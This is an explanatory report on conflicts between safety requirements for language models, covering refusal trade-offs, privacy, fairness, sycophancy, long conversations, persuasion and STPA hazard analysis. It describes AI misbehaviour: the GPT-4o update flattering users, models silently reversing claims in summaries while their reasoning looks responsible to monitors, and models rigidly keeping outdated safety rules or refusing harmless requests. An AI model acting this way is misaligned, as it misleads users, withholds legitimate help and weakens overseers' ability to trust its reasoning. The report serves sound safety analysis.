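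The study doesn't cover filters. A filter doesn't alter the model's parameters, so it cannot have side effects of this sort. Its drawbacks, listed in the table, are wrongly blocked requests and the collection of data about users.

### False statements

When a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old, the request is harmless and a well-trained model answers it. Refusal training only teaches the model which requests to decline, so it doesn't make the dose correct. The reward model doesn't reliably help either, because an annotator who doesn't know the dose may well prefer a confident wrong number to "I'm not sure". A harm filter would pass both "give 5 ml" and "give 15 ml". The service could refuse all questions about medicines, but then parents would get no help with the many it can answer correctly. Checking the number against a dosage table would work better, but this requires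 a different kind of filter and a reliable source.

Methods that reduce false statements can weaken refusals. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3-8B, an open model, to make false answers less likely. As they strengthened the adjustment step by step, they measured the model's accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions and the share of harmful prompts it answered unsafely.

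| Strength of adjustment | Accuracy | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Up to strength 2, neither effect is large. Beyond that, refusals decline much faster than accuracy improves. By strength 4, the model no longer refuses most harmful prompts, yet it still answers more than three-quarters of the factual questions wrongly. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to components inside the model that influence both false answers and refusals. Two existing methods for making models more truthful also led to more unsafe answers.

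Ordinary fine-tuning can do similar damage. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model on harmless common-sense questions, the share of unsafe answers on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 9.2%. A deployer that adapts a model to its own subject should therefore retest the model's refusals, even if the training data is harmless.

### Summaries that change the source

Safety training can also cause a model to make false statements. Suppose a fact-checker asks for a summary of a leaflet which claims that a vaccine causes infertility. If the model writes that the leaflet calls the vaccine safe, it misleads her about what the leaflet claims, even though the vaccine is safe.

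Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied this with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models generally hold to be true in one version and contradicted it in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate note that the claim is wrong. All 22 models and intermediate training stages were less faithful to the contradicting version. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when the models summarised without reasoning first.

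Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and was faithful to only two-thirds of the contradictory documents. But on safety-related subjects, it declined to write the summary in 46.6% of cases, which a user can at least see, and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, did worse after preference training. The share of its summaries of contradictory documents on these subjects that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, and the share that were faithful fell from 90.9% to 36.3%.

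To find out how much of this comes from safety training, Zahraei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the safety examples. Without them, faithfulness after preference training was 7.5 percentage points higher on safety-related subjects and slightly lower on factual and mathematical ones, but the model's score on safety tests fell from 80 to 48. Safety examples are therefore one of several causes, and leaving them out would reduce safety too much to justify the gain in faithfulness.

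The headline numbers probably overstate the harm. The study counts a summary as unfaithful if it changes "confirmed" to "claims", and many readers would welcome that caution in a summary of medical misinformation. Seven models also summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Their summaries were unfaithful between 37% and 46% of the time when the models did not reason first, but nearly always because of such hedging. Across all 4,592 responses, the models silently reversed only two claims. The test documents, unlike the posts, had presented their claims as the findings of large institutional studies. Silent reversal may therefore be a greater danger with reports and official papers, which hospitals, law firms and ministries are among the most likely to want summarised, than with social media posts.

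### Personal data

A model can memorise personal data during training, and it can also reveal what a user told it in confidence. Refusal training may teach it to decline requests for a named person's address, but the address is still in the parameters, and a differently worded request may extract it.

Meng and colleagues measured whether models refused direct requests for private information and whether they leaked memorised email addresses. In the smallest Llama model, one defence against harmful output reduced failures to refuse direct requests by 31% but increased leakage by 13%. In a published Mistral model with the same type of defence, refusals did not change and leakage rose by 60%. A developer who tested only direct requests would conclude that privacy had improved in the first model and stayed the same in the second.

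Evidence from deployed services supports the same conclusion. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests in nine areas on 121 models, with the providers' content filters left on. Privacy scores were only weakly correlated with scores in the other areas, averaging 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the direction of the correlation is ignored. The clearest exception was a correlation of 0.38 with safety alignment, the tendency to handle harmful requests safely. That would account for only about 14% of the variation in privacy scores (0.38² ≈ 0.14). Some of this correlation may come from the tests themselves, since one of the four privacy tests gives credit for refusing.

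In five of the seven model families that Deniz and colleagues compared, newer models scored at least two points lower on privacy than older ones. Privacy scores hardly changed in Google's Gemini and rose slightly in xAI's Grok. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, OpenAI's privacy score fell from 91.1 to 69.4 while its overall score rose from 78.0 to 81.8, so a better overall score is not evidence of better privacy. The comparison doesn't show why privacy scores fell, because successive models differ in size, training data and design.

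Under the frameworks, an organisation should also control how it obtains and handles personal data, which refusals do not affect. Inference-time mitigation can make this harder, because an operator has to keep records of what people wrote to recognise misuse across many conversations. These records may include questions about illness, debt or an abusive partner. Shorter storage and restricted access reduce the risk of a leak, but they also leave less material for detecting patterns of misuse.

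### Fairness and how to measure it

A model trained to avoid slurs and hateful text can still discriminate. Suppose an employer asks it to rate two job applications that are identical except for the name, and it politely gives Lakisha a lower mark than Emily. Neither answer breaks a rule the model has learned, and each looks acceptable on its own, because the unfairness is in the difference between them.

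Training a model to treat people fairly requires a measure of fairness, and reasonable measures conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a licence, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A system that judged everyone correctly would approve 60 and 30, so the first group's approval rate would be twice the second's. To approve 45 from each group, it would have to reject 15 qualified people from the first and approve 15 unqualified people from the second. The European guidelines call for avoiding unfair bias but do not specify which outcome is right. The answer depends partly on why fewer people in the second group are qualified, which cannot be determined from the model's outputs.

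The same problem affects published scores. In one of their fairness tests, Deniz and colleagues have models predict people's income and occupation, then measure how strongly the predictions are associated with characteristics such as sex or race. They use Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), and treat lower values as fairer. A model that predicted everyone's income correctly would therefore get a worse fairness score wherever men and women earn different amounts.

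Whether a defence appears to make a model fairer can depend on which test result is reported. With one of the privacy defences in the study by Meng and colleagues, the smallest Llama model agreed with stereotypes 23% less often, but its failures to refuse questions based on stereotypes more than tripled.

Developers similarly struggled to connect the principles of the EU's data protection law to technical choices, according to research cited by Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*. Di Scala and colleagues expect the same difficulty with the AI Act and propose a shared vocabulary that would link each component of a system to the requirements it supports or endangers. A recommender, for example, may support robustness by giving consistent results but harm diversity by repeatedly suggesting what is already popular. The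 vocabulary would help find such conflicts early but wouldn't resolve them. It is still only a sketch, and Di Scala and colleagues say it should not be treated as approval of a system.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) converts test results to a scale from 0 to 4 in eight dimensions. It reports the eight results separately because an average could obscure poor safety in a capable model. Fairness covers unequal performance or harm across groups and contexts, which a tester can measure once somebody has chosen the groups. The framework treats privacy as part of safety, but it would be better to report privacy on its own, because the two were only weakly related in the tests by Deniz and colleagues. The framework still needs testing in practice.

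When a buyer wants a single score, much of the result depends on the weights given to each criterion. Deniz and colleagues recalculated their ranking with different weights for six uses. For example, they gave privacy and factual accuracy more weight for healthcare, and secure code more weight for coding. Among the top 15 models, the leader changed in four of the six uses, and GPT-4o moved by up to 13 places. A hospital and a software company could reasonably choose different models based on the same test results.

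### Explanations

Under the frameworks, people should be able to understand how a system arrived at its output. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" explains little. The user cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter, or whether the subject, a single word or an earlier message triggered it. An operator can help by stating which rule applied. When a model does answer, the closest thing to an explanation is often the reasoning it writes before the answer.

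Zahraei and colleagues checked how well such reasoning accounted for unfaithful summaries. In GPT-4o's most common failure, the reasoning covered the summary's structure and style but never mentioned that the claim would change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually argued that the source was misinformation and then did not report what it said. Zahraei and colleagues regard Claude's pattern as more dangerous in practice because the reasoning looks responsible to a monitor. That is debatable, since anyone who reads Claude's reasoning can learn that it rejected the source, whereas GPT-4o's gives no warning.

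Asking for reasoning also made some models less faithful to the documents. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the gap in faithfulness between the two versions of a document grew from 26 to 41 percentage points. Claude was faithful to only 10% of the contradictory documents when it reasoned first, often because it treated them as satire or fiction. A deployer who asks for written reasoning to make a system more transparent may get worse answers and an incomplete account of them.

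### From small models to deployed services

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those behind the major services. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion, and the table of accuracy against refusals covers a single model with 8 billion. Large developers train for many goals at once and put filters around the model, and they can test for side effects before release.

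Individual results do not carry over even between small models. In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, direct preference optimization for safety worsened one measure of privacy by 28% in the smallest Llama model, but improved it by 9% in a larger Llama and by 3% in a Google model. Applying any of these percentages to a commercial service would be a mistake.

However, the problem can be worse in larger models. In the summarising test, Llama 3.1 had a gap of 7 points at 8 billion parameters and 26 points at 70 billion, and a commercial model had the largest gap. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models have firmer beliefs and detect contradictions more reliably. Tests on small models may therefore understate this particular conflict.

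Deniz and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on deployed services. In their data, models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to answer fewer harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39. There were exceptions. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude 3.5 both for resisting jailbreaks (90 versus 71 out of 100) and for answering harmless requests (88 versus 67). Because the data compare finished products, they cannot show that any one safeguard caused a particular weakness. They also cover only English, and the models are at least a generation behind the current ones.

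Most of the studies tested small open models, so their findings apply without extrapolation to organisations that run such models on their own computers. These organisations are also less likely than a large developer to have the staff to look for side effects.

### Are the conflicts inherent?

Some conflicts follow from the requirements themselves. To find out whether a service works equally well for all ethnic groups, an organisation needs to know the ethnicity of at least some users, but privacy is a reason not to ask. Consent and small test panels reduce this conflict without removing it. Accuracy and safety don't conflict when somebody asks for correct instructions for a nerve agent, because the model can decline without saying anything false. Similarly, a model can report what the vaccine leaflet claims and add that the claim is false.

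Most of the conflicts in the experiments seem to come more from particular training methods, because changing the training reduced them. Meng and colleagues found between 52 and 165 units inside a model that affected two risks in opposite directions, and kept those units' parameters fixed while training the defence. In the five cases they tried, this removed between 35% and 100% of the side effect. The privacy defence had raised the share of harmful instructions that the model did not refuse from 37% to 50%. With the units fixed, it raised the share only to 42%.

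Mahmoud and colleagues protected the parts of the model associated with refusals while training it on common-sense questions. Unsafe answers on AdvBench stayed at 0.6% instead of rising to 9.2%, and the model did almost as well on reasoning tasks as it did with the best ordinary method. To address unfaithful summaries, Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference data so that faithful summaries of contradictory documents counted as the better answers. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

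Simply telling a model to be faithful was less dependable. It helped most models but made five of fifteen worse. One of those five had often added a separate note that a claim was false, and the instruction to leave out all opinions ruled out such notes.

Distillation trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. Deniz and colleagues found that one distillation method cut a model's score for resisting misleadingly reworded questions from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100. Another method, applied to the same two base models, lowered the score only moderately for one and raised it for the other, so distillation does not have to cause such a loss.

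These repairs are encouraging, but each was designed for a conflict that researchers had already found, and most require access to the model's parameters. A deployer that uses a model through an API can only measure the side effects and ask the developer to fix them. A repair can also cause new side effects, so a developer that tracks nine risks has to measure all nine again after every change to the model.

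## Which harms cannot be recognised in a single answer?

Most filters and safety tests judge one request and one answer at a time, so they miss some harms. Advice that is good for most people can be dangerous for the person who asked. A conversation can do damage even if every reply in it looks acceptable. Someone can split a request for help with a crime into several that each seem innocent. A slight influence on one person can matter when a service has the same influence on millions. Safeguards against these harms need more information about the user, the situation or other conversations, so users usually lose some privacy.

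### The same advice for different people

Suppose a chatbot suggests 1,500 calories a day to a user who wants to lose weight. Many adults could follow this advice safely, but it could set back someone recovering from anorexia. Neither the question nor the answer shows which kind of user is asking.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a safety rating changes when the rater knows about the user. They used Reddit posts to write questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask, then gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a chronic illness, heavy debts and nobody to help them. Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the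 safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

For a generic user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". They scored as high or slightly higher for clients with low vulnerability. For clients with medium vulnerability, the score fell to about 4 for health advice but hardly changed for financial advice. For highly vulnerable clients, it dropped to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for all three models on both subjects.

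People who ask for advice often mention their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues also added one, three or five details about the client to each question. They chose the details either by what professionals considered most important for safety or by what users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists were much the same. With these details, the answers for highly vulnerable clients improved from 3 to almost 4, but they still scored about a point lower than when the judge knew nothing about the client. Encouraging users to say more about themselves would therefore help only a little.

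The size of the drop is uncertain because no doctors or financial advisers checked the ratings. A judge that reads a list of hardships may mark down almost any answer. Kempermann and colleagues take the similar results across models and subjects as some evidence that the judge is reliable, but the same judge produced all the ratings, so any bias it has would affect all the results. Still, advice written for nobody in particular probably suits people with several serious problems less well than it suits everyone else.

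Some services look for signs that a user is vulnerable. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has been switching users to a version for teenagers when age information or its own estimate suggests that they are under 18. This version limits conversations on sensitive topics and gives parents some controls. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports on a test by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which created more than a dozen accounts. In the test, parents often received alerts about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders late or not at all. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours, and that most of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had had enough time, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. The test was too small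 to give a failure rate, but alerts that need weeks of evidence would come too late in a sudden crisis.

To estimate age, a service has to analyse how everybody uses it, and adults it mistakes for children lose access to some conversations. Age is also a fairly simple signal. Recognising debt, illness or isolation would require collecting information that many people would not even give their employer.

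### Rules that no longer fit the situation

Whether an action is safe can also depend on what is happening around the user. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested whether 12 models would drop a safety rule once new facts had made it harmful. They used 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from a safety benchmark. Each had two versions with the same four options, and one version included an update that changed which option was best. They measured

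P(model keeps its choice after the update | its choice was correct before the update).

On average, the models kept the outdated choice in 32.4% of such cases, compared with 15.1% in similar tests of everyday common sense. The rate on the safety dilemmas ranged from 16.2% for Qwen3-32B to 77.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-highest rate, at 43.8%. A model's accuracy before the update did not predict whether it would change its choice afterwards. In dilemmas about limited resources, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 96% of the time before the update but kept 90% of those choices after the update made them wrong.

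Choi and Kwon also examined 121 written answers in which models failed in this way. Ten of the eleven models in this sample acknowledged the update every time, so they had not overlooked it. In 76% of the failures, the model said it would not take this kind of action under any circumstances. Claude dismissed the update as invented or manipulative in two-thirds of its failures.

That suspicion is sometimes justified. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files will also give a reason why deleting them is now the safe choice. Choi and Kwon measured only excessive rigidity, and they acknowledge that a model that accepts updates more readily may be easier to manipulate.

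They wrote 24 scenarios for agents to test whether filters would catch such mistakes. In one, an agent notices heavy disk activity on a file server, which fits a routine archiving job. Then a monitor shows that the process is scrambling files and has changed more than 4,000 of them in 90 seconds, as ransomware would. Making a note and waiting for a colleague was sensible before that reading, but now it would let the attack finish. Three filters that received only the agent's proposed action caught none of the 24 mistakes, because waiting looks harmless. A judge that also received the readings caught all 24 and blocked none of the correct actions. This is a best case, since the judge had the same clear information as the agent.

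On a company's server, that information is mostly technical. A similar check on an agent that manages someone's bank account or home would need a continuous record of their payments or movements.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval by flattering users or agreeing with them, even when this makes its answers less accurate or useful. A single compliment on a business plan is harmless and may be deserved. Harm arises when the model praises every plan, or agrees a little more each day with a user who suspects his neighbours of spying on him. Training on human preferences can encourage this. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a model may learn to exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers without improving the answers.

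The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. ChatGPT was soon praising almost any idea that users had. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) says users reported that ChatGPT even supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and that paying users were due to follow that day.

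OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn update "overly flattering or agreeable". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said the update had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for the kind of answer that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

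A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If feedback has a weight of 20%, the frank answer leads by

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point.

At a weight of 50%, the less flattering answer trails by half a point (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5). Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although neither answer's score on either signal has changed.

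Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behaviour stop a release even when the other results are good. Its account doesn't estimate how many people took bad advice from the model during those days.

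### Conversations that go wrong slowly

Sometimes a long conversation ends in an answer that is plainly unsafe. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google. At the start, 85% to 100% of the models' replies were safe, but as the conversation went on under persistent pressure from the user, the share fell to as low as 15%. Replies can also worsen quickly. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations of two to five exchanges in which the first reply broke no requirement but a later one did. An output filter could in principle catch these later replies, because each is faulty in itself, but a test that consists of one question cannot.

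Other conversations contain no reply that a filter should block. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes a single wrongful reply from harm that builds up over many replies, and from long-term changes, which a person may not notice, in their views and expectations. A lonely man might talk to a chatbot every evening and get kind replies, each of which a good friend could have given. After some months, he might stop calling his sister. Whether the chatbot harmed him depends on what he would have done without it, which isn't in the transcript.

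*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) describes a test for an early sign of such dependence. In a script of seven messages, a user reveals increasing distress and remarks that talking to the model feels different from talking to people. The test checks whether the model promises lasting companionship or takes on a role that belongs to a person. Such a promise is concerning, but seven scripted messages cannot show whether real users become dependent.

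OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often worrying conversations occur. The table applies those estimates to the 700 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in August 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People at 700 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,050,000 |
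| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,050,000 |

Some people belong to more than one group, so adding up the last column would count them more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the estimates considerably because such conversations are rare.

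These figures don't show that ChatGPT causes mental-health crises. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at three in the morning. The same percentages could come from a service that harms its users, helps them, or does neither. To find out which, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use it, ideally over months. Individual cases, some of which have led to lawsuits, don't establish the cause either. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* mentions one case that involved six weeks of conversation and another that reportedly developed over several months, but nobody knows how either person would have fared without the chatbot.

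A developer can improve a model's answers without knowing what caused a user's crisis, since encouraging suicide is wrong whatever the cause. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. They agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers, so even specialists often differ about what makes an answer good. In a set of difficult long conversations, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable. All of these figures measure how well answers follow the company's guidelines, not whether more users got help.

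Reminders to take a break are a milder measure. According to the OpenAI figures in The Korea Times, teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared. Some would have stopped anyway, so without a comparison group the effect of the reminders is unknown.

Safeguards that track a person over a longer period can recognise more harms. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes research on protection that carries over between chats, so that the model still responds appropriately when someone mentions suicide and later starts a new conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates meant to detect subtle signs of risk that emerge over time. However, tracking a person across chats means keeping records of very private conversations.

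OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that goes further by letting adults name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a possible crisis. Human review should reduce false alarms, which matter more here than with an ordinary filter because the company could wrongly tell a mother that her son may be in danger. But it also means that a stranger may read the conversation. Consent makes this easier to defend, but the feature can't help people who never sign up, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

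### Misuse divided into harmless requests

Someone planning a crime can break the work into questions that students, professionals and hobbyists ask every day. A filter should let these questions through, because almost everyone who asks them has a good reason. Only the combination of questions could reveal the plan.

For illustration, let one user in 100,000 be working on a certain crime, and let a certain kind of question be three times as common among such users as among others. After *n* independent questions of this kind, the odds that a user is planning the crime are about

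(1 / 100,000) × 3^n.

One question leaves the odds at 3 in 100,000, which justifies no action. Ten questions raise the odds to 0.59, a probability of about 37%, which justifies a closer look, though the user is still more likely to be innocent. In practice the evidence builds more slowly because the questions are not independent. A chemistry student who asks one question about a subject will often ask nine more.

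Operators rely on account enforcement and checks of whole conversations to catch such combinations. Some check of this kind is necessary because, in research cited by *EUDAIMONIA*, attacks spread over several messages succeeded against defences that had resisted single-message attacks. It is largely unknown how well these checks work. Companies such as Anthropic publish reports on the misuse they have detected, but these reports cannot show how much went undetected.

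An operator also sees only the requests that reach its own service. Companies could pool their records, but then an unfounded suspicion at one could follow an innocent user to all the others, and the pool would attract thieves and governments that want the data. Sharing only the accounts that a human reviewer has already checked would expose much less private information, but it would miss a plan whose parts look innocent to every company.

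### Persuasion across a population

A message arguing for a sugar tax is not harmful content, even if it persuades the reader. But if a campaign secretly used a chatbot to argue one side with millions of voters, it might change the result of an election, and a filter that checks each answer separately would find nothing to block.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such conversations are. In three experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system without knowing which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who had time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much more opinions shifted, on average, than in a control group that chatted with an AI system about a non-political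 topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached group. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion more closely than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

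In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

Most of this effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

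One conversation therefore has little lasting effect. A lasting shift of two points might still decide a close vote if it reached enough people. Repeated conversations might also add up, but nobody has tested this yet. But the participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes discussing politics. Few voters would do that with a campaign's chatbot, and a rival campaign could use one too. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about elections, although they are strong evidence of how persuasive a single conversation can be.

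There are few remedies. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Making replies shorter and slower removed the advantage in the experiment, but on a general service this would frustrate users who want long explanations. A campaign that runs its own open-weight model could also ignore these limits.

A provider can also analyse use across its whole service. It could count how often its model argues for each side of an issue, or look for groups of accounts that produce similar messages for voters. OpenAI's figures on mental health come from a similar count. Published totals reveal little about individuals, although software first has to read and classify their conversations. The totals also don't show whether anyone changed their mind. To study that, outside researchers would need transcripts linked to people's opinions,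 and sharing such transcripts is risky. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and withheld the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work. The transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion.

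## How are hazards found and limited in the system built around a model?

A hospital that offers its patients a chatbot has information that no filter can get from the chatbot's answers, such as which medicines each patient takes and whether a pharmacist is on duty at night. Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices use such information to look for hazards in the whole system, including the people in it, before anyone is hurt. Researchers have begun to apply one of their methods, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to systems built on language models. It reveals many hazards unrelated to harmful content and also helps determine what agents should be unable to do.

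### Model or system?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024) that most questions about a model's safety cannot be answered without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, for instance in the scanners that email services run on attachments and links.

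They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful regardless of use. They also think their argument is weaker for bias and accidents than for misuse.

Safety engineers, however, had long held much the same view of accidents. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) draws on their work to separate what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. Suppose a test finds that a model gets 2% of medicine doses wrong. Whether those errors injure anyone depends on whether patients believe the answers and whether a pharmacist sees them first. The effect on a country depends on whether people still have somewhere else to ask. Participants in a US research workshop, reported in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), also agreed that safety depends on context. They noted that a robot that spills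 water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of somebody who needs care.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

Biology is probably the strongest example for this reply. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard part for a terrorist was the laboratory work, where most questions would be ordinary biology. That was a reasonable view in early 2024. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann reported that models had overtaken experts with doctorates on some benchmarks of abilities useful for biological and chemical misuse. Doing well on a benchmark is different from helping with laboratory work, but a model that could correct a beginner's mistakes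 in the laboratory would provide something a search engine does not. If the model is also open-weight, an attacker can run it without filters, and the only remaining obstacle is gaps in the model's knowledge.

A provider that runs the system can also limit sensitive answers to verified users, as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes. A hospital could let its pharmacists ask which dose of a drug is fatal, but refer patients who ask to a crisis line. The proposal is only an outline, and it doesn't cover models that people download. Rare and very dangerous knowledge therefore has to be dealt with in the model, at least if anyone can download the model, while most other hazards depend on the setting.

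### Working through STPA for a hospital chatbot

Many older methods of safety engineering examine one part at a time. Failure mode and effects analysis, for example, lists the ways in which each part can fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales, and multiplies the scores:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection.

This works well for a valve whose failure rate is known but less well for AI, as Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) found when they interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. One said that you often don't know whether a problem is 10% or 90% likely. If severity is scored 9 and detection 5, the product is 45 with a likelihood score of 1 and 405 with a likelihood score of 9, so the ranking depends mostly on a guess. The method also tends to miss accidents in which every part works as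 its designer intended.

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or device that should have kept the system within safe limits did the wrong thing, or did the right thing too late. The aviation, car and rail industries use the method, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages.

Suppose a hospital wants to apply them to a chatbot that answers discharged patients' questions about their medicines. The chatbot reads each patient's medication list from the hospital's records and can pass a question to the pharmacist on duty.

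The analysts start with the losses, the outcomes that the hospital and its patients find unacceptable. Here these might be the following:

- L1: A patient dies or is injured.
- L2: Private health information reaches someone who should not have it.
- L3: Patients no longer trust the hospital's advice.

They then list the hazards that could lead to these losses. In STPA, a state of the system is a hazard if it could lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. For example, a chatbot that shows doses in small print is a hazard because a patient may have poor eyesight. The right-hand column of the table covers an ordinary content filter, which looks for abuse and dangerous instructions.

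| Hazard | Losses | Would a content filter catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| H1. A patient has received advice that is wrong for their medicines or condition | L1, L3 | No: wrong advice can be polite and plausible |
| H2. The chatbot is using an outdated medication list, or another patient's | L1, L2 | No: nothing in the answer looks wrong |
| H3. A patient in an emergency has not been told to get urgent care | L1 | Rarely: it may notice talk of suicide, but not an allergic reaction |
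| H4. Someone else can read a patient's conversation | L2 | No: the fault is in the login, not in the text |
| H5. A patient has received instructions for an overdose, or abuse | L1, L3 | Yes, in most cases |
| H6. A patient cannot get an answer to an urgent but harmless question | L1, L3 | No: an over-strict filter can cause it |

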